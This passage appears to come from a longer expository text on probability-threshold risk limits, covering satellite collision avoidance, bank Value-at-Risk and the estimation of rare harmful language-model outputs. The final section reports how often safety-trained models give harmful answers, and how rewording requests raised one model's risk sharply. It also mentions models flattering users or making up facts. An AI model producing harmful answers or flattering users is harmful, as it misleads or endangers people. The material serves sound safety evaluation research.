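The uniform prior is a reasonable choice when there is no reason to expect one displacement over another, but some displacements may still occur more often than others. This matters when operators combine the risks from many conjunctions into one figure, as small risks were added up in the skier case. Morris and colleagues obtained a combined collision probability of about 0.012 for the Hubble Space Telescope between 2021 and 2024. This figure implies 12 collisions for every 1,000 such telescopes only if true displacements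 are spread as evenly as the prior assumes.

They compared the combined figures with a flux model, which treats debris somewhat like a gas and estimates how often it would hit a spacecraft of a given size. The two methods agreed closely for NOAA 20, but for ICESat-2, a satellite that measures ice, the combined figure was much higher than the flux model's. This was surprising because they had expected any error from the uniform prior to make the combined figure too low. At least one of the methods must be inaccurate for that orbit, but the comparison cannot show which.

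A prior based on past conjunctions would be an obvious improvement, but it is difficult to estimate because most recorded conjunctions have large miss distances, and the probability of a collision depends on the very small ones. When Morris and colleagues tried using such a prior with the Hubble data, the fit was so poor that they suspected an error in their own implementation.

The combined probabilities can also exaggerate how much manoeuvring helps. For Terra, avoiding every conjunction above the limit would remove 91% of the collision risk according to these probabilities, but the average detection rate is 71%. The corresponding figures are 46% and 39% for Fermi and 67% and 70% for NOAA 20.

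### The false confidence theorem

Balch and colleagues argue that dilution is one case of a general problem with using probability distributions to represent epistemic uncertainty. The probabilities of "collision" and "no collision" must sum to 1, so if poor data give little support to "collision", the rest of the probability goes to "no collision", even though the data do not support that either.

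Their false confidence theorem applies to any method that turns data into a continuous probability distribution for an unknown quantity θ, provided that the density almost always has a finite maximum. For any true value of θ, any confidence level 1 − α below 100%, and any frequency p below 100%, there is a false claim about θ to which the method will assign confidence of at least 1 − α in at least a fraction p of repeated data sets.

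The proof is short.

1. The highest point of the density may vary from one data set to another. Choose a number η that it stays below with probability at least p.
2. Draw a region B around the true value, small enough for its volume to be α/η.
3. When the density stays below η, the probability it gives to B is at most η × α/η = α.
4. Probabilities are additive, so the claim that θ lies outside B receives at least 1 − α. This claim is false, because B contains the true value.

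The satellite calculation follows the same pattern. With circular errors of standard deviation S, the density never exceeds 1/(2πS²), so a disc of radius R has a probability of at most πR²/(2πS²), or R²/(2S²). For S/R = 10 this is 0.5%. At that ratio, even if the objects are on course for a head-on collision, the method always gives at least 99.5% confidence to the false claim that the displacement is longer than R.

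Collecting more data concentrates the density and shrinks the region B, but it does not remove the problem. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether such a small region matters. In many applications the affected claims would have no practical interest, but in satellite work the size of the spacecraft fixes the region, and the affected claim is the one the operator is asking about.

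They also conclude that the frequentists, who judge a method by its error rates in repeated use, are right about epistemic probability and the Bayesians wrong. The theorem doesn't fully support this conclusion. It applies to repeated data with the true value fixed, whereas a Bayesian method is meant to be calibrated on average over the true values that the prior describes. The theorem's result and Bayesian calibration can both hold, as in the example of the million conjunctions.

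### Belief, plausibility and the ellipsoid rule

The alternative that Balch and colleagues propose uses two numbers for each claim. A belief function measures how much the evidence supports the claim. A plausibility function measures how far the evidence fails to count against it. They are related by

Pls(A) = 1 − Bel(not A).

With ordinary probabilities, belief and plausibility are always equal. Without the additivity requirement, an analyst with very poor data can assign a belief of 0 to both "collision" and "no collision". The plausibility of a collision is then 1, meaning the data have not ruled it out. The gap between belief and plausibility resembles the gap between the lowest and highest values in a set of probabilities.

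Dropping additivity is not enough by itself, since a belief function that is almost additive would behave almost as badly. Balch and colleagues therefore adopt the Martin–Liu validity criterion, which limits how often a method may strongly support something false. For every false claim A and every α between 0 and 1,

Pr(Bel(A) ≥ 1 − α) ≤ α.

For example, a false claim may receive a belief of 99% or more in at most 1% of data sets.

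Ordinary confidence regions satisfy this criterion. A 95% confidence region contains the true value in at least 95% of repeated data sets. Suppose an analyst assigns 95% belief to every claim that holds for all values in the region, and 0 to every other claim. A false claim does not hold for the true value, so it can receive 95% belief only when the region does not contain the true value, which happens at most 5% of the time.

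This leads to a simple rule for satellites. The analyst draws an ellipsoid around each predicted position, large enough to contain the true position with a chosen probability. The operator manoeuvres if the distance between the ellipsoids is less than the combined radius of the two objects. Poor data make the ellipsoids larger, so the operator manoeuvres more often. In the 50-metre example, under a two-dimensional version of the rule with a 95% region, the operator would not manoeuvre when S is 10 metres but would in the other three cases.

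If the ellipsoids extend to four standard deviations, each contains the true position about 99.9% of the time. The chance that at least one of them misses is at most 0.227%, even if the errors in the two orbits are related, so the rule fails to flag at most 0.227% of real collisions. This figure can't be compared directly with a limit of 10^-4, because it is a share of actual collisions and the limit applies to the computed probability that a conjunction is a collision. The guarantee requires unbiased, approximately normal errors and accurate covariance matrices, which Balch and colleagues say may not hold when a prediction extends too far ahead or is based on too little data.

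### The dispute over confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, agreed that the Bayesian calculation misleads in this case but thought a confidence distribution could solve the problem. This looks like a Bayesian distribution, but it must have correct error rates over repeated data. They built one directly for the distance between the satellites, whereas the standard method starts with a distribution for the displacement and derives the distance from it.

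A simulation tested the Bayesian method and the confidence distribution on two satellites that only just collide, with a combined radius of 2 and a true distance of 1.99. It used 100,000 data sets at each of several noise levels. As the noise increased, the Bayesian method assigned a higher probability to a miss. The confidence distribution assigned more than 95% confidence to a miss in only 5% of the data sets, as it should. When the estimated distance is 5 and the standard deviation of the error is 2.5, the confidence distribution assigns 22% confidence to a collision, while the Bayesian method assigns it a probability of about 5%.

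Martin, Balch and Ferson (2021) replied in *Response to the comment Confidence in confidence distributions!* that a confidence distribution is reliable only for one-sided claims, such as the claim that the distance is below some value. They simulated satellites at a true distance of 2, and the confidence distribution tended to give high confidence to the false claim that the distance is at most 1.5 or at least 2.5. They conceded, however, that satellite operators care only about one-sided claims. The method of Cunen and colleagues therefore works for satellite collision avoidance, though it is not free of false confidence in general.

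Martin and colleagues suggest fixing the problem by turning the distribution into a plausibility function. If C(d) is the confidence that the distance is at most d, then the plausibility of d is 1 − |2C(d) − 1|, which is highest at the median. The belief in a claim is 1 minus the highest plausibility of any distance that the claim excludes. In their simulation, belief in the false two-sided claim tended to be low under this method.

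*Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) defends confidence distributions on different grounds. The theorem assumes a continuous density, but the confidence distribution for the satellites can put positive probability on a distance of exactly zero, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to it. In the example with an estimated distance of 5, that probability is about 13.5%. However, false confidence also appeared in the simulation, which didn't rely on the theorem, so this defense doesn't rebut that result.

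### Whether to manoeuvre when the data are inconclusive

Hejduk and colleagues, writing for NASA's conjunction assessment programme, accept that a low collision probability in the dilution region is not evidence of safety. They label such cases "No Conclusion", but still recommend treating the probability like any other low one and not manoeuvring the satellite.

Hejduk and colleagues argue that an operator should need positive evidence of danger before manoeuvring, because manoeuvres have their own risks and drawbacks. Thrusters can stick, and a scientific mission may lose data until it returns to its normal orbit. They also point out that operators already accept a great deal of collision risk. Models estimated that there were about 500,000 pieces of debris at least 1 centimetre across, which is large enough to end most missions, while the catalogue then held about 22,000 objects. Operators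 could therefore do nothing about roughly 95% of possible collisions. A new radar, the Space Fence, was about to reveal many more small objects, most of them poorly tracked. Hejduk and colleagues saw no reason to start avoiding these objects merely because the radar could detect them.

To estimate the workload, they applied two more cautious rules to about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018 involving twelve NASA spacecraft. The maximum-probability rule shrinks the covariance step by step and uses the highest probability found. In the 50-metre example, that would be 1.5% for every row in the dilution region. The ellipse rule requires action when the 95% region for the displacement touches the collision disc. The table shows how many dilution-region conjunctions would require action.

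| Time before closest approach | Standard probability above 10^-4 | Maximum probability above 10^-4 | Ellipse overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 33 | 75 | 335 |
| 2 days | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 3 days | 59 | 111 | 378 |

The maximum-probability rule roughly doubles the number of actions in the dilution region and multiplies the total by about 1.6. Hejduk and colleagues thought this might be manageable with the existing catalogue but not with the Space Fence, which they expected to multiply the number of conjunctions by three to ten. The ellipse rule requires six to ten times as many actions in the dilution region as the standard rule. Using a 99% region instead of a 90% one made little difference.

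These figures show that the ellipse rule would require a great many manoeuvres, but not that the standard rule is safe enough. The argument from undetectable debris is also weaker than it looks, because having to accept an unavoidable risk is no reason to accept one that a manoeuvre could remove. The choice of rule should depend on how many manoeuvres it takes to prevent a collision.

The Bayesian calculation answers this if its probabilities are calibrated, which depends on the uniform prior. Avoiding conjunctions with a true risk of 10^-4 takes about 10,000 manoeuvres for each collision prevented, and at 2 × 10^-5 it takes 50,000. An operator willing to make at most 10,000 manoeuvres per collision prevented should then apply the same probability threshold inside and outside the dilution region, as NASA recommends. An operator who instead wants to guarantee catching a certain share of collisions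 needs something like the ellipsoid rule, however many manoeuvres it requires.

### Testing the miss distance

A different approach is to assume that a collision will happen and see whether the data contradict this. Morris and colleagues explain a simplified version of such a test, which Elkantassi and Davison had proposed. If the objects are on course for a direct hit, the probability of getting an estimated miss distance of at least D purely through error is, for circular errors,

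p_obs = exp(−D²/2S²).

Statisticians call this a p-value. The operator stays on course only if the p-value is below a chosen limit. With a limit of 10^-4, the operator would wrongly stay on course in only 1 of every 10,000 direct hits, however good or bad the data are.

The p-value differs from the probability of a collision. In the formula used earlier for detection rates, the computed probability is approximately the p-value multiplied by R²/2S². That factor causes dilution because it shrinks as the data get worse. In the 50-metre example, the p-value is 0.0004% when S is 10 metres, 36% at 35 metres, 97% at 200 metres and 99.95% at 1,600 metres, so only the 10-metre case, which has good data, counts as safe.

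*Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (Carpenter, Davison and colleagues, 2025) recommends judging conjunctions by the probability of missing a real danger and says that a proper version of this approach avoids dilution. One co-author, Matthew Hejduk, had helped write NASA's defence of its default.

In *Statistical Inference on the Miss Distance Compared to Collision Probability*, Elkantassi, Chavez-Demoulin and colleagues (2025) applied the test to about 75,000 real conjunctions supplied by NASA, using the data available about 12 hours before closest approach. They proved that the p-value is never smaller than the computed collision probability, so at the same limit the test must flag at least as many conjunctions as the standard rule. At 10^-4, the test flagged 11,576 and the standard rule flagged 315. When they raised the test's limit to 0.1, it flagged 5,246 but did not flag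 79 of those 315.

The study counts those 79 as "missed detections", but only because the two rules disagreed. The data contain no actual collisions, so they cannot show which rule was right. Elkantassi and colleagues report that the p-value distinguished collisions from misses better in the work of Carpenter and colleagues, where half of the cases were constructed to be collisions. This supports using the test to rank conjunctions, but it is weaker evidence about the burden on operators, because real collisions are extremely rare and even a small rate of false alarms means many unnecessary manoeuvres.

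Better tracking would reduce that burden. When Elkantassi and colleagues divided all the covariance matrices by 100, which cuts the standard deviations to a tenth, the test flagged 1,791 conjunctions at 10^-4 instead of 11,576. The standard rule flagged 197.

A preliminary NASA analysis cited by Morris and colleagues found that using the p-value with a limit of 10^-4 would require about eight times as many manoeuvres. Morris and colleagues consider the burden too high for many operators even at a limit of 0.01. With a limit of 0.1, the p-value would still detect about 90% of direct hits, more than the standard rule detected on average for any of their three spacecraft. They suggest that a known detection rate could be worth the extra manoeuvres for large constellations whose satellites manoeuvre automatically.

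### NASA's current limits

NASA (2026) keeps the computed collision probability as the main measure in the August revision of its handbook for operators. It recommends a manoeuvre when the probability exceeds 10^-4 or the estimated miss distance is less than the combined radius. The manoeuvre should reduce the probability by a factor of about 30, to around 3.2 × 10^-6 or lower, without pushing any other conjunction above the limit.

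The miss-distance condition can require action even when dilution keeps the probability below 10^-4, but it would rarely help. If two objects are heading for a direct hit and S/R is more than 71, the estimated miss distance has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of being below R.

NASA also tells operators to check whether the data are good enough to act on. An object usually fails this check if analysts have had to project its orbit over a longer period than its tracking data cover. The handbook does not treat such data as a sound basis for a manoeuvre, because the manoeuvre could make a collision more likely.

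## Value-at-Risk limits at banks: changed markets and changed models

Banks limit their traders' risks with a measure called Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days, usually 1%. They estimate it from past market movements, so the estimate can be too low when markets change. Banks also compute VaR themselves, so the people bound by the limit may be able to influence the estimate.

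### What a VaR limit permits

Let L be the loss on a portfolio over the next trading day. The 1% VaR is the smallest amount V for which

Pr(L > V) ≤ 1%.

If a bank's VaR is $80 million, it should lose more than that on about one day in 100, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days.

A VaR limit is a probability-threshold constraint. A trading unit's VaR is within a $95 million limit exactly when Pr(L > $95 million) ≤ 1%. The action is holding the portfolio overnight, the harm is a loss above $95 million, and ε is 1%.

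Regulators also use VaR to set the capital a bank must hold against trading losses. A lower VaR therefore lets traders take larger positions and the bank hold less capital.

### Historical simulation and the calm window

Most banks estimate VaR by historical simulation. O’Brien and Szerszen (2014) studied five large US banks for the Federal Reserve in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*, and three of the banks used the standard version of this method.

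1. The bank records the daily changes in the prices and rates that affect its positions, of which there can be several thousand. The five banks used between one and five years of history, about three on average.
2. It applies each past day's changes to the positions it holds now. This gives the profit or loss that today's portfolio would have made on that day.
3. It ranks these results from the largest loss to the largest gain.
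4. It reads off the loss that 1% of the days exceeded. With 500 days, this is roughly the fifth-largest loss.

The method works without assuming a particular distribution of losses, such as a normal distribution, but it assumes that tomorrow will resemble a day drawn at random from the window. This assumption makes it vulnerable to distribution shift. Suppose that losses are normally distributed, the window is 500 days long, and the standard deviation of daily losses suddenly doubles and stays at the new level. Ignoring sampling error, the VaR then adjusts as follows.

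| Trading days since the change | VaR, in calm-period standard deviations | True chance of a larger loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.33 | 12.2% |
| 50 | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| 250 | 4.11 | 2.0% |
| 500 | 4.65 | 1.0% |

At first, losses exceed the VaR twelve times as often as they should. A year later, they still exceed it twice as often as they should, because half of the window consists of calm days. When markets calm down again, the VaR is too high because the window still includes volatile days.

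Before the financial crisis, the Swiss bank UBS relied on five years of "relatively positive growth" for its VaR and stress tests, according to *UBS report lists failures in risk management*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net about the bank's own review. UBS reported a net loss of 20.9 billion Swiss francs for 2008, mainly because of losses on US real estate and other credit positions.

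### The exceedances of 2007 and 2008

An exceedance, or exception, is a day on which the loss exceeds the VaR. *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season*, another Risk.net article, collected the exception counts that investment banks reported for the third quarter of 2007. UBS had 16 exceptions to its 1% VaR and Credit Suisse had seven. An accurate model would average about 0.6 per quarter.

Other banks reported a 5% VaR, which losses should exceed on about three days a quarter. Bear Stearns had ten exceptions, Goldman Sachs five and Lehman Brothers three. Lehman's count matched the expected number a year before the bank collapsed, so a normal count in one quarter was no evidence that a bank was safe. Over 2007 and 2008, according to the consultancy McKinsey, many banks reported more than 30 exceptions, when three to five would have been normal.

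The 16 exceptions at UBS were its first since 1998. If it had none in the roughly 2,200 trading days from the start of 1999 until that quarter, its average rate over the whole period was about 0.7%. That is below the 1% target, even though the VaR had been too high for years and then far too low for a few months.

O’Brien and Szerszen found the same pattern using confidential daily records. The crisis period in their data begins in June 2007.

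| Bank | Exceedance rate before the crisis | Exceedance rate during the crisis | Crisis rate as days per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 10 |
| 2 | 0% | 10.0% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 3.4% | 8 or 9 |
| 4 | 0% | 5.1% | 13 |
| 5 | not reported | 2.7% | 7 |

Over the full period, only one bank's rate differed significantly from 1%. The crisis rates probably understate how often trading losses exceeded the VaR, because the banks counted fees and interest as trading income but left them out of the VaR. This income could keep a reported loss below the VaR when the trading loss alone exceeded it.

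Some losses were also far larger than the VaR. On bank 2's worst day, the loss exceeded the VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis period.

Exceedances also came in clusters. One test for clustering compares the chance of an exceedance on the day after another exceedance with the chance after a day without one. If the model is accurate, both are 1%. Another looks at the number of days between exceedances. Over the full period, O'Brien and Szerszen strongly rejected independence for all five banks. Within the crisis, both tests showed clustering at banks 1, 4 and 5, but the evidence was weak for bank 3 and absent for bank 2. Clustering matters because a bank that can absorb one large loss every few months may not survive several within two weeks.

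The main cause was that VaR adjusted slowly. The size of daily profits and losses varied mostly within quarters, while VaR varied mostly over longer periods. The five banks' VaRs rose together during the crisis, but the rise took months.

O’Brien and Szerszen compared the banks' figures with a GARCH model, which updates its estimate of volatility every day. If σ²ₜ is the variance forecast for day t and eₜ₋₁ is the previous day's forecasting error, then

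σ²ₜ = b₀ + b₁σ²ₜ₋₁ + b₂e²ₜ₋₁.

In this model, a large surprise raises the next day's VaR. During the crisis, this faster updating led to fewer exceedances than the banks' own models had, and they did not cluster, but there were still too many. The model also overreacted to single large losses, and because it was fitted to each bank's total profits and losses, it could not show which positions were risky.

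O'Brien and Szerszeń (2017) report in *An evaluation of bank measures for market risk* that the banks' VaRs became too high again after the crisis. This gave banks a legitimate reason to want models with lower estimates, which makes it harder to judge a bank that adopts one.

### The JPMorgan model change

In early 2012, JPMorgan Chase's Chief Investment Office held a large portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. In January the office's VaR exceeded its limit. The bank then adopted a new VaR model for the office, and the breach disappeared while the portfolio kept growing.

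The US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) is the main public investigation of the case. Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the subcommittee's findings for investors, reports that the new model cut the office's VaR by half overnight. The bank had not tested the model properly, and staff entered the data by hand. The bank withdrew the model in May 2012, after the losses became public. Four months later, another revision lowered the bank's overall VaR by 20%.

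JPMorgan's internal task force later found that staff had run the calculation on spreadsheets that contained errors. One formula was meant to divide the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum, which halved every result. If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the formula should give 10/105, or 9.5%, but it gives 10/210, or 4.8%. It is not clear how much of the fall in VaR this error caused.

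The investigations emphasised different causes. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) criticised the office's judgement, its execution and the way it reported problems to senior managers. According to GlobalCapital's *VaR Model Errors Masked Derivatives Losses, Says JPMorgan*, the task force's final report blamed operational errors in the new model for masking more than $6 billion in losses. Risk.net's account of the Senate findings, *JP Morgan manipulated VAR and CRM models at London whale unit*, emphasised the office's efforts to reduce its capital requirement and give its traders more freedom.

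These explanations are compatible. Managers of a unit that is over its limit have strong reason to question a calculation that makes the VaR too high, but little reason to question one that makes it too low. So even if mistakes are equally likely in both directions, more of those that lower the estimate will go uncorrected.

### Pressure on the estimate

A trading unit that exceeds its VaR limit can sell some positions, which reduces the true risk, or switch to a model that produces a lower estimate. Changing the model may be much cheaper because it avoids selling at a loss and preserves the chance of future profits.

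This can happen without any dishonesty. Suppose that a unit's true VaR is $100 million and its limit is $95 million. The unit has five defensible, unbiased models whose errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of $10 million. Each model has a 31% chance of putting the VaR below the limit, and there is an 84% chance that at least one of the five does so. The lowest of the five estimates averages about $88 million. If the unit adopts the lowest, it will usually appear to comply without having changed its portfolio. This is the same selection effect as before, but with a search over models instead of actions.

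Pressure can also affect the record of losses used to check a model. According to Insider Monkey, the Chief Investment Office changed how it valued its positions when it began to lose money day after day in early 2012. If traders report smaller losses, fewer losses exceed the VaR, and a poor model looks more accurate than it is.

A bank could require a unit that is over its limit to meet that limit under the old model until people who do not answer to the traders have tested the new one. This would be more reasonable than forbidding model changes while the unit is over its limit, because some changes correct real errors and keeping a bad model might force needless sales.

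### The Basel backtest and its power

Regulators check VaR models by backtesting, which compares past estimates with the profits and losses that followed. The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, set out the best-known version in its *Supervisory framework for the use of “backtesting”* (1996). This test counts how many of the last 250 trading days had a loss greater than the 1% VaR.

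A bank's capital requirement was based on its ten-day VaR multiplied by at least 3, and the count determined the exact multiplier. The table shows the multiplier for each result and the probability of that result for models with different true exceedance rates.

| Zone | Exceptions | Multiplier | True rate 1% | True rate 2% | True rate 3% | True rate 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 3 | 89.2% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
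| Yellow | 5–9 | 3.4 to 3.85 | 10.8% | 53.1% | 65.1% | 19.0% |
| Red | 10 or more | 4 | 0.03% | 3.0% | 22.1% | 80.5% |

In the yellow zone, the bank can avoid the increase by showing that its model is sound. In the red zone, the increase is normally automatic and the supervisor investigates the model.

The power of a test is the probability that it detects a fault that is really there. If exceptions are independent and the true rate is 2%, the probability of a green result is

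Σₖ₌₀⁴ C(250, k) × 0.02ᵏ × 0.98²⁵⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.006 + 0.033 + 0.083 + 0.140 + 0.177 ≈ 0.439.

The test therefore has only about a 56% chance of detecting a model whose exceedance rate is double what it should be. The Basel Committee used three zones because it recognised that no single cut-off would reliably separate good models from bad ones. A supervisor would need more than six years of daily data to distinguish a 2% rate from a 1% rate with at most a 5% chance of error in each direction, and by then both the bank and its markets would have changed. Testing risk estimates is far harder still for harms much rarer than 1%.

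The penalties are also too small to remove the incentive to underestimate risk. If losses are normal, a model with a true exception rate of 2% gives a VaR about 12% lower than an accurate one. Its higher exception count raises the average multiplier from 3.05 to 3.32, but the bank still holds about 4% less capital on average. At a true rate of 5%, it holds about 8.5% less. These figures hold if the supervisor always applies the increase and never rejects the model. *Is there a “good” Measure of Market Risk during a Financial Crisis?* (2013) similarly concludes that the capital penalties appear too weak to make banks choose the most reliable model.

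The 1996 framework acknowledges that a sudden change in markets could cause many exceptions in a short time, all for the same reason. The supervisor might then only ask the bank to update its model quickly. The Basel Committee meant this leniency for extraordinary circumstances, and it is fair to a bank that could not have predicted the change. But underestimated risks also do the most damage in those circumstances.

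### Expected shortfall and stressed periods

Even an accurate VaR does not measure how large the losses beyond it might be. A position that has a 0.9% chance of losing $1 billion each day and otherwise loses nothing has a 1% VaR of zero. Two independent positions like this have about a 1.8% chance of at least one such loss, so their combined VaR is $1 billion. Each position satisfies any VaR limit by itself, but the two together may not, which is similar to the problem of the two skiers.

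Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst outcomes. After the crisis, the Basel Committee decided to replace the 1% VaR in its capital rules with expected shortfall over the worst 2.5% of outcomes. In the example, each position has an expected shortfall of 0.9/2.5 × $1 billion, or $360 million, and the pair's is $720 million. A trader can no longer hide a huge loss by keeping its probability just below 1%. For normally distributed losses the change makes almost no difference, because the 1% VaR is 2.33 standard deviations and the 2.5% expected shortfall is 2.34. When extreme losses are more common than the normal distribution implies, the 2.5% expected shortfall is usually higher than the 1% VaR.

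The new measure, expected shortfall, still depends on the data. If a disaster has a 0.1% chance of happening each day, there is a 78% chance that a 250-day window does not contain it, and historical simulation then leaves it out of both VaR and expected shortfall. Expected shortfall is also harder to estimate, because it averages losses over the worst 2.5% of days, which is only about six days out of 250. O'Brien and Szerszen's GARCH estimates of expected shortfall were reasonably close to actual losses before the crisis, but during the crisis they underestimated the average loss on days when the VaR was exceeded.

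The committee also required banks to use data from a period of severe stress, so that they could no longer report low risk merely because the last few years were quiet. It first added a stressed VaR to the capital requirement, and later made banks calibrate expected shortfall to a stressed period. The next crisis may still affect different markets or be worse than any in the record.

These changes do not stop a bank from choosing a favourable model. The new rules, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, therefore require a trading desk to show that its risk model reproduces its actual profits and losses closely enough. They also require extra capital for risks with too few observed prices. Banks that fail these tests, or choose not to take them, use the standardised approach, in which regulators supply the formula. The bank then no longer makes the estimate itself, but traders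 can still look for positions for which the formula requires too little capital.

### Legal status in 2026

The Basel rules have legal force only where governments adopt them, and by 2026 the largest jurisdictions had not fully done so. The European Commission postponed the new market risk rules by two years, then adopted temporary changes to them in June 2026. Avcioglu (2026), in *EU delays new market risk capital rules for banks by 3 years*, reports that the changes would apply for three years from January 2027 unless the European Parliament or the Council objected. They include a multiplier that offsets increases in required capital for the banks affected. The Commission made the changes because EU banks compete with banks in countries that had delayed the rules, not because it doubted expected shortfall.

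The Commission also planned permanent changes, according to Wilkes (*European Commission plans permanent changes to FRTB*, 2026). These were still unsettled in December, when Wilkes reported that the Commission was likely to drop a rebate connected with the standardised approach (*EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms*, 2026).

US federal regulators published a second Basel III proposal in March 2026, following one in 2023. Mondaq's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* describes a shift in the capital rules as a whole from banks' internal models to more standardised calculations. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) pointed out in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the proposal had no implementation deadline.

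Some banks elsewhere already operate under the new rules. Wood (2026), in *Already under FRTB, some banks hope for modelling reprieve*, reports that Bank of Montreal and UBS both chose the standardised approach, so neither uses its own expected-shortfall model to set its capital under these rules. Both thought their regulators might still follow the softer US version.

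## Harmful language model outputs: estimating probabilities too small to observe

Some harmful answers from language models are so rare that a practical test may not produce even one. A bank's supervisor needs years of data to check even a 1% limit. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability 10^-6 and answers a billion queries a day, it will give about 1,000 harmful answers a day. A developer who checks 10,000 answers before release has only about a 1% chance of seeing one.

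Language models normally choose each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities they compute, so the same query can produce different answers. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five openly available models with safety training 313 harmful requests that did not try to trick them. For each request, they compared 10,000 random answers with the answer produced by choosing the most probable token at every step.

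| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, most probable tokens only | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Another language model, the judge, classified the answers as harmful or harmless. At this scale, if it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, a perfectly safe model would seem to fail on 63% of the requests. A constant error rate can't explain the whole pattern, because the judge found far fewer failures for Olmo than for the smallest Llama model. But the judge may wrongly flag some models' harmless answers more often than others'.

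### The rule of three

A test without a single failure still limits how large the risk can be. Suppose that each answer is harmful with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that n answers are all harmless is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

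p ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 10^-4 requires about 30,000 answers without a failure. A limit of 10^-6 requires about three million.

The test is also hard for a safe model to pass. If the true risk is half the limit, the model has a 22% chance of giving 30,000 answers without a failure. If the risk is a tenth of the limit, the chance is 74%.

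The rule of three applies only to the distribution of queries in the test. Suppose that one query in 100,000 is of a dangerous kind that produces a harmful answer 10% of the time, and that all other queries are safe. The overall risk is 10^-6, and a test of 30,000 queries has a 74% chance of containing none of the dangerous kind. If dangerous queries later rise to one in 100, perhaps because users have learned about them, the overall risk becomes 10^-3. A model that met a limit of 10^-4 when it was tested would then exceed that limit by a factor of ten.

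The bound also covers only the harm that the judge detects. If the judge misses 20% of the harmful answers, a clean test shows that 0.8p is at most 3/n, so the bound on the true risk is 3.75/n. The developer then needs 37,500 clean answers instead of 30,000 to establish the same bound.

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces the number of answers needed by drawing them from a different model, in which harm is more common, and then correcting for the difference. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x to a query, and Q(x) the probability that the sampling model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if not. The risk for that query is

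Σ P(x) h(x) = Σ Q(x) × [P(x)/Q(x)] × h(x),

where the sums run over all possible answers. The right-hand side is an average over answers from the sampling model, so a researcher can estimate it from n such answers:

p̂(a) = (1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ).

An answer's weight is P(x)/Q(x), its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the sampling model. For example, if the original model gives a harmful answer with probability 10^-6 and the sampling model gives it with probability 10^-2, each appearance counts as 10^-4 of a harmful answer. The estimate is unbiased as long as the sampling model can produce every harmful answer that the original model can.

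An unbiased estimate can still be far too low almost every time. Suppose the original model has two kinds of harmful answer. It openly agrees to a harmful request with probability 10^-6, and it begins with a refusal but then complies with probability 9 × 10^-6, so the true risk is 10^-5. The sampling model openly agrees half the time, but refuses and then complies with probability only 10^-6.

In 1,000 answers from the sampling model, about 500 openly agree, each with a weight of 2 × 10^-6. There is a 99.9% chance that the other kind does not appear, and the estimate is then about 10^-6, a tenth of the true risk. Because all the observed weights are equal, this estimate looks precise, with a conventional 95% confidence interval of about 6% either way. In about one experiment in 1,000, an answer of the other kind appears with a weight of 9 and raises the estimate to about 0.009, which is 900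 times too high. These rare overestimates make the estimate correct on average, but a developer who runs the experiment once will almost certainly get the low figure, and the model would then pass a limit of 5 × 10^-6.

### How well the 500-sample estimates hold up

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to the same five models and 313 requests. For each model, they used a tenth of the requests to choose a sampling model from a set of candidates. Candidates that gave more harmful answers provided more cases to count, but they also differed more from the original model, which made the weights more uneven. They then took 1,000 answers per request from the chosen sampling model and compared the estimates with those from 10,000 ordinary answers.

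Most of the estimates agreed closely. The researchers report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling and could estimate probabilities of about 10^-4 from 500 samples. At that probability, 500 ordinary samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time.

The comparison with ordinary sampling is weakest at the low probabilities where importance sampling is most useful. If one of 10,000 answers is harmful, the ordinary estimate is 10^-4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4. An importance-sampling estimate could therefore agree with the ordinary one and still be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

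The researchers also left out requests for which the ordinary sample contained no harmful answers. This creates a selection effect. If the true risk is 10^-5, there is about a 10% chance that the ordinary sample contains a harmful answer. If it does, the request enters the comparison with an estimated risk at least ten times too high. Requests with even lower risks were mostly excluded. The results are therefore good evidence for the method at risks of about 10^-3 and above, but we can't tell from them how accurate it is much below 10^-4.

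The researchers also estimated how often two of the models flattered users or made up facts in reply to harmless but leading questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest when the behaviour was rare. They used only 20 questions for each behaviour.

### From one query to many

Each of these estimates applies to one particular wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each without changing their meaning, and the estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, rewording raised Phi-4's estimated risk from just under one in a million to 19%.

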